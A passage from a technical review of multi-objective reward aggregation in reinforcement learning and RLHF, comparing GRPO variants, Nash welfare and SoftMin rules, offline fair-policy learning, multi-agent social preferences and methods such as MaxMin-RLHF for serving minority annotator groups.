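$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \sigma_i A_i}{\sum_i w_i \sigma_i} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (r_i - \mu_i)}{\sum_i w_i \sigma_i}.$$

DVAO's numerator is the ordinary weighted sum minus its group mean, as in GRPO. DVAO therefore ranks the responses in a group in the same order as GRPO, and a high raw reward can make up for a low one to the same extent. The updates differ only in size, and DVAO's are never larger than GRPO's.

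Jiang and colleagues nevertheless report much better results for DVAO than for GDPO. They started from a 4-billion-parameter model with 25.8% accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. GDPO improved compliance with the length limit, to 97.8% of answers, but accuracy fell to 13.4%. DVAO reached 42.2% accuracy, with 99.9% of answers within the limit. A version that averages separately standardised rewards as GDPO does, but omits GDPO's last step over the batch, reached 38.8% accuracy. Averaging therefore can't fully explain GDPO's collapse, and the batch step or the implementation probably contributed. However, Liu and colleagues had found that omitting the batch step sometimes made training fail. *Learn What's Left* reports better results for GDPO than for DVAO, so their ranking evidently depends on the model, the length limit and the implementation.

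In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also start from the observation that some objectives saturate early and keep their share of the updates. One of their methods multiplies the total reward by a larger factor whenever the model reaches a new efficient trade-off on validation data. With REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't standardise within groups, this raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.5% when accuracy had the largest weight, but lowered it from 79.8% to 78.8% with equal weights. The factor is the same for every reward dimension, so it changes the size of the updates but not the balance between rewards. Under GRPO's standard formula, it would cancel out. Their other method does change the balance, using the objectives' gradients to estimate how much each contributes to overall improvement.

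Stuck and noisy rewards can cause problems for adaptive weights, as they do for the minimum. A reward that no policy can raise has a low average, which SA-MRPO treats as room for improvement, so its weight stays high. *Learn What's Left* also tests corrupted scores by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed fraction of responses, regardless of their length. With 10% corrupted, no method lost more than half a percentage point of correctness. With 30% corrupted, GDPO lost 5.9 points, SAW 2.3 and SA-MRPO between 2.1 and 2.7. DVAO lost 10.2, about as much as training had added, because it gives more weight to rewards with more spread and the false zeros increase the spread of the length reward. These figures come from single runs.

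## Learning fair policies in small decision problems

A language model usually receives all its rewards at the end of one response, but a delivery robot or a game-playing agent collects them over many steps. A non-linear aggregation rule then affects how the agent must choose each action, as well as which final outcome is best. Researchers study this mostly in small simulated worlds, where it is easy to see what a policy does and why.

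### Why past rewards matter

Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards. It picks the best last action for every state, uses those results to pick the best action one step earlier, and so on. This works with a weighted average because the rewards already collected add the same amount to every option's total, so they can't change which option is best. It can fail with a product, because the best option can then depend on the rewards already collected.

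In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) give an example with three actions, which earn rewards of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The products of the two rewards are 9, 16 and 9, so the second action is best. But if the agent has already collected (2, 0), the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products 11, 24 and 27, and the third action is best. A policy that depends only on the current state can't distinguish these two cases.

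The usual remedy is to add each reward's running total to the state. Dynamic programming then works again, but on a much larger problem. If each total can take 100 values, two rewards turn every original state into 10,000 states, and five rewards turn it into 10 billion.

The effect of past rewards on the agent's choice depends on the rule. Suppose the agent starts with $g$ of the first reward and none of the second. If it maximizes the product, it switches from (4, 4) to (1, 9) once $9(1 + g)$ exceeds $4(4 + g)$, which happens at $g = 1.4$. It switches at $g = 3$ if it maximizes the minimum, and at about 2.96 if it maximizes SoftMin with $k = 1$.

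How the product ranks actions also depends on how high the totals already are. With (100, 100) already collected, (9, 1) leads to a product of 11,009 and (4, 4) to 10,816, so the lopsided action ranks higher. SoftMin still ranks (4, 4) higher, because adding the same constant to both totals never changes its ranking. An agent that maximises SoftMin over two rewards therefore only has to remember the gap between the two totals, while one that maximises the product has to remember both totals.

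### Averaging before or after the rule

The same three actions also show the difference between the welfare of expected returns and expected welfare. Suppose the agent has collected no reward yet and chooses between (9, 1) and (1, 9) by tossing a coin. Its average rewards are (5, 5), whose product is 25, but the product of the rewards in every episode is 9.

| Policy | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
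|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | log 25 | log 9 |
| Always (4, 4) | log 16 | log 16 |
| Always (9, 1) | log 9 | log 9 |

The coin toss is best by the first measure and (4, 4) is best by the second. No weighted average selects (4, 4), as with (0.4, 0.4) in the earlier example.

Expected welfare is the right measure for a collapse within single episodes. Suppose half of a language model's responses are helpful but unsafe and the other half are safe but useless. Both rewards average 0.5, so the welfare of expected returns is the same as for a model that scores 0.5 on both every time. Only a rule that combines each response's rewards before averaging can distinguish the two models. GRPO does this if the designer sets each response's reward to the product of its raw rewards, but SA-MRPO's weights depend on batch averages, which are identical for these two models.

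Expected welfare also falls when a reward is low in every episode. Long-run averages are still the better basis when the rewards belong to people who deal with the system repeatedly. Mandal and Gan use these averages in their definition of Nash welfare and in their regret bounds.

With expected welfare, the designer also has to choose between forms of Nash welfare that are otherwise interchangeable. Compare a policy that always earns (4, 4) with one that earns (1, 1) half of the time and (9, 9) the other half. The variable policy has the higher average geometric mean (5 versus 4), but the steady policy has the higher average log-product (log 16 versus log 9). Both policies earn equal amounts of the two rewards in every episode, so the two forms differ here only in how they treat risk. The log form also penalizes collapse far more heavily, because one possible episode with a reward of zero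 makes the average minus infinity.

The welfare of expected returns doesn't require memory of past rewards, but it has a different complication. Whether (9, 1) is a good action depends on what the policy does in other episodes. It is valuable if the policy mostly earns (1, 9), and much less so if it already earns (9, 1) most of the time. An algorithm therefore can't judge actions one by one and has to optimise all their probabilities together. In the example, this means choosing $p_1, p_2, p_3$ to maximise

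$$\log(9p_1 + 4p_2 + p_3) + \log(p_1 + 4p_2 + 9p_3).$$

This is a concave function, so standard methods find its maximum efficiently.

### How hard expected Nash welfare is to maximise

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, which means that, unless P = NP, there is some fixed factor for which no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within that factor of the best one. The theorem holds even if the environment is deterministic and the agent knows all of it in advance.

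The proof translates a known hard problem into a decision problem. An agent meets indivisible items one at a time and gives each to one of $n$ people, who receives a reward equal to the item's value to them. The best policy then produces the division of the items with the highest Nash welfare, and Euiwoong Lee showed in 2017 that even approximating that division beyond a certain factor is hard.

The welfare of expected returns avoids this difficulty because a coin toss between two people can, in effect, cut an item in half.

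The hardness result is less discouraging for a designer with three or four rewards, because the number of people in the proof can grow with the size of the problem. With few rewards and coarse totals, dynamic programming over states and running totals remains feasible.

Another example in the same paper shows that an agent can do much worse if it ignores past rewards. One of $n$ users, chosen at random, gets a reward of 1. The agent then reaches the same state regardless of which user was chosen, and picks one user to leave out while everyone else gets 1. An agent with memory leaves out the user who already has a reward, so everyone ends with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. An agent without memory can only guess, and a wrong guess leaves someone with nothing, which makes Nash welfare 0. Its expected Nash welfare is therefore $1/n$, or 0.1 with ten users.

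### Q-learning with a welfare function

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state, and corrects the table after every step. The paper's modified version, Welfare Q-Learning, stores a list of expected rewards in each cell, one per dimension. Suppose the agent is in state $s$ after $c$ steps and has collected $R_{\text{acc}}$. Apart from occasional random exploration, it takes the action

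$$a = \arg\max_{a'} W\big(R_{\text{acc}} + \gamma^c Q(s, a')\big),$$

where $W$ is the aggregation rule and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, it updates the table by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma Q(s', a^*) - Q(s,a)\big], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} W\big(\gamma Q(s', a')\big),$$

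where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

The agent takes its collected rewards into account when it acts, but not when it chooses $a^*$ in the update. The table therefore predicts what an agent without memory would earn later, which can be less than this agent could earn.

The three actions from earlier show how this can go wrong. Suppose the agent first chooses between ending the episode with (5, 5) and taking (2, 0), after which it picks one of the three actions. Ignoring discounting, the table's estimate for taking (2, 0) is based on choosing (4, 4) later, which gives a total of (6, 4) and a product of 24. The agent therefore takes (5, 5), for a product of 25. But if it had taken (2, 0), it would have counted that reward in its next choice, picked (1, 9) and finished with (3, 9), for a product of 27. The paper accordingly does not claim that the learned policy is optimal.

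It does claim that the table always converges, whatever the aggregation rule. The proof relies on each update shrinking the distance between any two tables by at least a factor of $\gamma$. This appears to fail near ties. Suppose two tables both estimate about (2, 1) for one action and (1, 2) for another, but a tiny difference makes the first action slightly better in one table and the second slightly better in the other. The tables start almost identical, but one passes back (2, 1) and the other (1, 2), so after the update they can differ by almost 1. The algorithm may well converge in practice, but this argument doesn't prove that it always does.

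### Taxis and treasure

The paper tests the algorithm in two grid worlds. In the first, a taxi carries one passenger at a time between several pairs of locations. Each pair has its own reward dimension, which gains 30 for every delivery, and an invalid pick-up or drop-off subtracts 10 from every dimension. In the second, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid collects gold, gems and swords that appear and disappear at random, with one reward dimension for each resource.

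Three methods serve as comparisons for Welfare Q-Learning. The first maximises a weighted average of the rewards, using the weights that a search found to give the highest Nash welfare. The second learns a separate policy for each reward and switches between them at an interval chosen by the same kind of search, which was 227 steps for the taxi. The third uses Welfare Q-Learning's table but ignores past rewards when it acts.

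Welfare Q-Learning had the highest average Nash welfare in both worlds over 50 runs. In the taxi world, the weighted average had the lowest Nash welfare and the highest total reward because it kept serving the closest pair of locations. No choice of weights led to deliveries for every pair. Switching between separate policies came close to Welfare Q-Learning there, since a good taxi policy serves one route for a while and then another. Switching did worse in the resource world because the agent walked past nearby resources of the wrong type. When the taxi acted without memory, its Nash welfare and total reward both fell, even though the table was the same.

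Changing the rewards' units had the effect that the axioms predict. With all resources worth the same, the weighted average mostly neglected swords. When the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems instead. The Nash policy collected roughly the same mix both times. (Its scale invariance is only approximate in practice, because the implementation adds a small constant to each reward before taking logarithms.)

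These are favourable tests for a product because rewards accumulate over 10,000 steps, so every total can get well above zero, and the table is small enough to learn by trial and error. Even here, learning slowed as the number of routes grew.

### Learning from recorded episodes

Kim and colleagues work on the offline version of the problem, where an algorithm has to learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't try anything out. They write the objective as

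$$J(\pi) = G\big(\mathbb{E}[F(R)]\big),$$

where $R$ is the list of total rewards in an episode, $F$ applies to each episode and $G$ applies after averaging. If only $G$ is non-linear, $J$ is the welfare of expected returns. If only $F$ is, $J$ is expected welfare. Using both gives objectives between the two, or quite different ones.

To handle $F$, they add the running totals and the time to the state and replace the reward at each step by the increase in $F$,

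$$\tilde r = F(R_{\text{acc}} + r) - F(R_{\text{acc}}).$$

These increases add up to $F(R)$ over the episode, so when $G$ is linear, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. With a logarithm, raising a total from 1 to 2 adds 0.69, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds 0.11. The agent therefore has an incentive at each step to raise whichever reward total is lowest.

A non-linear $G$ requires the joint optimisation described above. For each recorded step, the AETDICE method estimates the ratio of how often the best policy would take it to how often it appears in the data. It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighted by these ratios. It also learns a weight for each component of $F$, which at the solution equals that component's marginal weight under $G$. A penalty keeps the policy close to the data.

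$G$ uses a parabola instead of the logarithm for values below 1, so negative values don't break the calculation. A reward at zero therefore has a marginal weight of 2, whereas the logarithm would make it infinite. This protects a collapsed reward less than true Nash welfare does, and makes $G$ depend on the rewards' units.

In a 50-step taxi world with two groups of passengers, a policy trained on expected welfare consistently served both groups within an episode. A policy trained on the welfare of expected returns served only the first group in some episodes and only the second in others. In one recorded situation, the taxi had served the first group three times by step 25. The policy trained on expected welfare then switched to the second group, while the other policy kept serving the first.

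Each policy did badly on the measure the other was trained to maximize. On expected welfare, the policy trained for it scored 1.197 and the other scored 0.110. On the welfare of expected returns, the first policy scored 1.130 and the second scored 1.804. These scores are logarithms, so the gaps correspond to factors of about three and two.

The drawback of balancing rewards within each episode is easier to see in a maze with two goals, where the agent earns more of each reward the closer it stays to that reward's goal.

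| Policy trained on | Expected welfare (log) | Welfare of expected returns (log) | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare | 6.67 | 8.73 | 165 |
| A rule halfway between | 5.91 | 9.01 | 212 |
| Welfare of expected returns | 4.06 | 9.74 | 284 |
| Equally weighted average | 3.64 | 3.81 | 417 |

The weighted average earned the most total reward, but its low scores in the other columns imply that nearly all of it came from one goal. The Nash policy that balanced the rewards in every episode earned 42% less in total than the one that balanced them only on average. An agent that visits both goals spends part of the episode travelling between them. Balancing every episode is worth the lost reward only if a single lopsided episode does harm.

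The comparison in a three-goal maze was less clear. The policy trained on the welfare of expected returns earned a higher plain sum than all three weighted-average policies, 214 against 177 to 203. No policy can earn a higher sum than a well-trained policy that maximises it, so the weighted-average policies were probably either poorly trained or not weighted equally across the three goals. On expected welfare, an existing offline algorithm that used the transformed reward scored 7.20, ahead of AETDICE's 6.79. A designer who only wants expected welfare may therefore not need the more elaborate AETDICE.

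Both approaches need more varied data than ordinary offline learning, because the recorded episodes have to cover the relevant states with different running totals. If the taxi always serves the first group first, the dataset has no examples of what to do when the second group is ahead.

### Safety as one of the rewards

Kim and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged walker to be efficient, using the score $\text{speed}^{\rho}/\text{energy}^{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.1$, saving energy mattered so much that the walker often fell over, which ended the episode and stopped the energy use.

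They then added a posture score for staying upright, and maximised

$$\log \mathbb{E}[\text{efficiency}] + \log \mathbb{E}[\text{posture} - \text{threshold}],$$

with the threshold at 80% of the highest possible posture score. This is the Nash welfare of two average scores, with the threshold as the zero point of the second. The walker stopped collapsing. The formula applies the logarithm to the average posture score, however, so very upright episodes could in principle still make up for an occasional fall. Applying it to each episode would remove that possibility, but then a single episode below the threshold would leave the objective undefined.

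A logarithm also has no upper limit, so a large enough gain in efficiency can always justify moving a little closer to the threshold. The exponential rule

$$U(R) = -\sum_i e^{-kR_i},$$

a form of what some AI-safety researchers call soft maximin, does have one. It ranks single outcomes exactly as SoftMin does, so it limits compensation in the same way. For an agent with one reward for productivity and another for remaining easy to switch off, even unlimited productivity can pay for only a limited loss of control.

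The limit on how much safety can be traded for productivity depends on the starting rewards. With $k = 1$ and both rewards at 1, an unlimited gain in productivity could offset a drop in the safety reward to 0.31. If productivity starts at −2 instead, it could offset a drop in safety from 1 to about −2.05. SoftMin gives the most weight to the lowest reward, which is productivity when the agent is doing badly at its task. A designer who always wants safety to come first has to give it a larger weight or make it a constraint.

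Adding more safety rewards creates the opposite problem. A very low score on any one reward can outweigh all the other scores and nearly rule out an action. If each of 20 rewards independently gave a very low score to 5% of actions, about 64% of actions would get at least one. An agent under such a rule may choose actions mainly to avoid very low scores, with little regard for how useful the actions are.

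### Choosing learners by Nash welfare

A designer can also use Nash welfare only to choose among trained agents, as *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* does. The agents in each group learn separately, and most have a social preference, an extra term that depends on how the others are doing. Some agents see the others' true rewards, while others estimate them from what they themselves would have earned in the same position. The researchers tried many settings with three training runs each, then selected one by total return and one by Nash welfare. They retrained the selected settings eight times with new random seeds.

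With $\bar R_i$ for agent $i$'s return averaged over many episodes, their measure is

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\big(1 + \max(\bar R_i + c,\, 0)\big)\Big) - 1.$$

The offset $c$ is 5 in a game called Escape Room and 0 in the other two. The 1 inside the logarithm makes the measure more lenient than the geometric mean. For example, four agents with 380 apples each and a fifth with none would score about 115, while their geometric mean would be 0.

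In Clean Up, five agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. The small difference in harvest between the setting selected by total return and the one selected by Nash welfare is well within the variation between runs, but the agents divided the apples and the work very differently. Under the setting selected by total return, the poorest agent got about 5 apples and the two lowest earners did 86% of the cleaning. Under the one selected by Nash welfare, where agents dislike being ahead of or behind the others, the poorest got about 252 apples and the two lowest earners did 51% of the cleaning (an equal share would be 40%).

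Most of that improvement came from the type of learner rather than from how the researchers tuned it. For 16 of the 21 types they tested with five agents, the two criteria selected the same setting. For one of the other types, the setting with the higher Nash welfare in the tuning runs had slightly lower Nash welfare in the new runs, at 61 against 65. Three tuning runs are evidently too few for small differences to be reliable.

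In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples that grow back only if some are left, and they can fire a beam that reduces its target's reward by 50. This is the game with the failure mode mentioned earlier, equality with low production.

| Agents | Total return | Nash welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social preference | 211 | 30.1 | 27.9 |
| Averse to inequality, selected by total | 271 | 15.2 | 0.3 |
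| Averse to inequality, selected by Nash welfare | 209 | 29.8 | 27.0 |
| Benevolent, seeing true rewards | 657 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Own reward rescaled, no social preference | 302 | 42.0 | 31.2 |

For the agents averse to inequality, selecting by Nash welfare lowered the total return from 271 to 209, the level of agents with no social preference. It also raised the poorest agent's return from almost nothing to 27. Calling this a failure seems too harsh if the aim is a fair distribution, but it is reasonable if the aim is to find agents that have learned to cooperate.

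The agents in the bottom row, which take no account of each other, had a higher total and a higher Nash welfare than the pair of settings in question. This suggests that the measure doesn't inherently favour low production. The inequality-averse agents apparently had no setting that was both productive and even, so choosing by Nash welfare gave an even one. The bottom row also has the highest Nash welfare of all, so a high score doesn't show that agents are concerned for others. The benevolent agents produced by far the most apples, but one of them took about 560 of the 657.

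The order of averaging matters again in Escape Room. Three of five agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave and gain 10 each. If the same two agents leave every time, the total is 17 and Nash welfare is 6.96. When agents were also given a running record of everyone's estimated returns, which reduces the reward of an agent that has been ahead, they shared the work of pulling the lever. They coordinated less well, and the total fell to 13.1, but the lowest average return rose from −1 to 1.27 and Nash welfare rose to 7.50.

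This improvement is visible only because the measure uses long-run averages. In every successful episode, some agents still pay while others leave, so a rule applied to each episode separately would not score the group any higher for taking turns.

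## Training one language model for groups who disagree

When the rewards belong to groups of people who compare a language model's responses, the designer has to learn the rewards from those comparisons. Collapse then means that a minority's preferences have no effect on the finished model. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains one reward model on everybody's comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is already an aggregation rule, although nobody chose it. It adds that some of the work on explicit alternatives is still at the preprint stage.

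### One reward model for two groups

Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a majority that picks response A over response B 90% of the time, and 20% come from a minority that picks A 10% of the time. In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, so the reward model learns a score gap of $\ln(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$ between A and B. The gap would be 2.20 if the model were trained only on the majority's comparisons and −2.20 if it were trained only on the minority's. The pooled gap is therefore off by 1.15 for the majority and by 3.24 for the minority, and it puts A above B even though the minority usually prefers B.

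Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this into a general bound. If $\phi^*$ stands for the parameters of the pooled reward model and $\phi_u^*$ for those that fit group $u$ alone, then

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{4D},$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $D$ limits the size of the model's features, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. More data doesn't remove the error. A second theorem carries it over to the policy: compared with a policy trained for group $u$ alone, the pooled policy costs that group an amount that also grows with $\epsilon$ and $1 - \eta_u$.

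This impossibility result is narrower than its name suggests. With more than two groups, $\epsilon$ is positive only if some other group is further from group $u$ than from every remaining group, so the bound is uninformative for a group in the middle, which a pooled model may serve quite well. The benchmark is a policy trained for one group alone, and if two groups really disagree, no single policy can match that benchmark for both, whatever the aggregation rule. The theorem therefore shows that pooling can leave a group worse off than a policy of its own would, but it takes experiments to show that another rule does better.

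In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with two different sets of preferences and varied the size of each group. With equal numbers, a single reward model predicted the two groups' choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. At a ratio of ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging preferences systematically disadvantages minority groups. That study also used controlled data, and it changed only the reward-learning stage.

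### Finding the groups and training for the worst-off

MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group. The designer often doesn't know who belongs to which group, so an expectation–maximisation algorithm infers it. The algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the model that makes their choices most likely. It then retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In a test with 60 simulated annotators from two groups, every annotator was in the right group after four rounds. However, the algorithm was given the number of groups, and the groups were equal in size. A group of five among the 60 would be harder to find.

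The policy then maximises

$$\min_u \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy on that group's reward model, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). If another group then becomes the worst-off, training switches to it. The objective is the minimum of the groups' average rewards, which makes it a welfare function of expected returns, so a single response doesn't have to be a compromise between the groups.

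A small test used GPT-2 to write film reviews. The majority, with 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive reviews. This is an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of simulated groups. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model over the original. When the ratio is ten to one, the second group in each pair is the minority.

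| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5, 60.0 | 56.0, 52.0 | 55.1, 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5, 56.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 54.0, 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8, 55.6 | 55.9, 52.6 | 56.0, 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF's groups were of equal size, so the middle column is a fairer comparison than the last, over which its lead is much larger. It beats the middle column for all six groups, but by less than three points for five of them, and one of the 50 test prompts is worth about two points. For the second group in each pair, moving from ten-to-one data to balanced data accounts for between 46% and 80% of the gap between the last column and MaxMin-RLHF. A designer who knows which annotators are in the minority could get that part of the improvement by reweighting the data, without a new aggregation rule.

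### What comparisons reveal about a reward's zero and unit

A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero, so adding 5 to every score from the minority's reward model would not change its predictions. But with that change, the minority might never have the lowest average reward, and MaxMin-RLHF would then train for the majority alone. The algorithm as Chakraborty and colleagues state it does not align the groups' zeros, so which group counts as worst-off depends partly on the zero each reward model ends up with.

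*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) removes this freedom by requiring that some known policy earn the same average score $C$ on every reward. If that policy is the starting model, the worst-off group is the one that has gained least from training. That gain is a meaningful quantity, but a minority that the starting model served badly gets no extra weight for starting worse off.

The unit is also a problem, because comparison data set it by how consistently a group chooses, which may not reflect how much the group cares. In the standard model of comparisons, a score gap of 1 means that a group picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. A group that picks A 90% of the time gets a gap of 2.20 and one that picks it 60% of the time gets 0.41, even if both care equally. People can choose inconsistently because they don't care, because they label carelessly or because the group's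 members disagree with each other. The unit matters little for one group alone because, as *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes, multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks any pair of responses. It matters once a rule weighs one group's scores against another's.

Suppose response A scores 2.0 above the starting model for the majority and 0.1 above it for the minority, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.3 above it. The policy can give A some of the time and B the rest. The results below show how often it gives A under each rule, without the drift penalty. The first set uses these scores, and the second multiplies the minority's scores by five, as they might be if its annotators had been more consistent.

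| Aggregation rule | Share of A | Share of A, minority's scores × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100% | 100% |
| Nash welfare | 58% | 58% |
| Minimum | 0% | 40% |

With the original scores, the minimum rule lowers the majority's score by 1.5 to raise the minority's by 0.2, which is the kind of trade Harsanyi objected to. The trade may be less lopsided than it looks, since noisy labels could have made the minority's gain look smaller than it is. The average also depends on the units, although in this example it switches to B only when the minority's scores are multiplied by more than 7.5.

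Each rule needs something that comparisons don't supply. The average needs a common unit, Nash welfare needs a zero for each group, and the minimum and SoftMin need both. SoftMin also needs a sharpness $k$ expressed in the common unit. Nash welfare needs the least, because a designer can set the zeros by choosing a reference policy, whereas nobody knows how to check whether two groups' units match. Its result is independent of units only if the drift penalty stays outside the product. If the designer subtracts the same penalty from each group's reward first, rescaling a group's reward changes the result.

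### Nash welfare with learned rewards

In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) make Nash welfare their main rule and study how much data it needs. They assume the designer knows which party (a person or group) made each comparison. In their opening example, half of the population gives three options A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. In the pooled data no option beats another, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. B has both the highest Nash welfare and the highest minimum reward.

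Using a separate reward model for each group isn't enough by itself, since the rewards still sum to 1 for all three options. B is the unique winner only because Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that always give the same response to a prompt. If welfare is computed from expected returns, tossing a coin between A and C does equally well.

To make the product meaningful, they write each party's reward as

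$$R_m(s, a) = \theta_m \cdot \phi(s, a) + C_0, \qquad C_0 > BL,$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features of the prompt and response, $\theta_m$ is the party's weights on them, and $B$ and $L$ are upper limits on the size of each. The constant $C_0$ makes every reward positive and cancels out of every comparison. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a different $C_0$ can lead to a different policy. Like any offset added before multiplying, a larger $C_0$ pushes the rule towards the plain average, and a designer who isn't sure how large the scores can get will choose a large one to be safe.

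The learning method first estimates all the parties' weights jointly, assuming they are combinations of a few shared patterns. Around each party's estimate, it then forms a set of weights that the data can't rule out. It scores each policy pessimistically, by its Nash welfare under the least favourable weights in these sets, so a policy that looks good for a party only because there is little data on its responses gets a low score.

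With $M$ parties, $n$ comparisons from each, $d$ features and $r$ shared patterns, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best by at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2 + \frac{d r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)},$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The factor $C^*$ is small if the comparisons cover the kind of responses that the best policy would give. Sharing patterns pays off only with many parties. With 1,000 features and three patterns, the first two terms in the bracket come to about 71 for 1,000 parties, compared with about 1,000 for estimating each party separately. For two parties they come to about 31,000, so the bound gives no reason to share when there is just a majority and a minority.

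Zhong and colleagues prove the same rate for the average and the minimum, and conclude that the choice of rule mainly determines the social aim rather than how hard the rewards are to learn. This seems to conflict with the result of Zhang and colleagues, in which learning under the geometric mean can become exponentially slower as parties are added. The difference is $C_0$, which keeps every value away from zero, where the geometric mean is steep. If no party's value is off by more than $e$, the average and the minimum are off by at most $e$, and the geometric mean by at most

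$$\frac{C_0 + BL}{C_0 - BL}\; e.$$

With $BL = 1$, this factor is 21 for $C_0 = 1.1$ and 2 for $C_0 = 3$. It is part of the constant, so the equal rates don't show it. Nash welfare is therefore easy to learn precisely when $C_0$ makes it resemble an average.

Rules with the same upper bound can also differ in how sensitive they are to one badly estimated party. If one of five parties' values is off by 0.3, the average is off by 0.06, but the minimum can be off by 0.3. When parties supply different amounts of data, the bound uses the smallest amount for all of them, which makes the average look as error-prone as the minimum.

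In simulations with 24 parties and no language model, the joint method came closer to the best Nash welfare than separate estimates did. Pooled reward models fell far short of it no matter how much data they had, and giving each party equal weight in the pool didn't eliminate the shortfall.

Some preferences can't be represented by scores, such as cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For these, Zhong and colleagues average the parties' preference margins directly and look for a random mix of responses that no other response beats. This method needs neither scores nor a zero point. But because it still averages, it gives no reason to prefer the compromise in the example with A, B and C, where all the averaged margins are zero.

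All of this assumes that annotators report their preferences honestly. Zhong and colleagues cite later work by Kleine Buening and others showing that a party can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences under such methods, including Zhong and colleagues' own.

### When the worst-off group is small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) is the most direct test of MaxMin-RLHF since 2024. It repeated the GPT-2 experiment with smaller minorities and found that the two groups reach rough parity only when the minority share is at least about 20%. The original experiment used exactly 20%. The likely cause is error in the minority's reward model. The bound on that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from the minority, so reducing its share from 20% to 1% makes the bound about 4.5 times as large.

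Their alternative keeps the minimum rule but learns the reward models together. One shared layer, trained on everyone's comparisons, extracts a few common traits, and each group has its own weights for them. They tested it on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short text, while the minority also wanted short text but cared more that it was positive. For the mathematics problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority elaborate ones. The table gives the average score by the minority's true preferences.

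| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

The last row uses the same minimum rule with the true rewards, so the gap to that row comes from learning the rewards, not from the rule. Shared traits helped small minorities on both tasks, but separate models were better on mathematics when the minority was 15% or more. Separate models also did better on mathematics with a 1% minority than with a 5% minority, which is hard to explain unless results vary a lot between training runs.

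These tables score only the minority, but the majority is affected too. While the minority is the worst-off group, every update follows the minority's reward model. If that model is wrong, the majority loses reward without the minority gaining it. Averaging has the opposite weakness. It gives a small group little influence, though this also limits the harm from errors in that group's reward model.

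Pessimism can make this worse. Suppose the majority's value is 0.6, give or take 0.05, and the minority's is 0.8, give or take 0.4. The pessimistic values are the low ends of these ranges, 0.55 and 0.4, so the minimum rule treats the minority as worse off although it is probably better off. Training then favours responses whose value to the minority is well known, which may not be the responses the minority likes best. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the same uncertainty penalty from every group's value.

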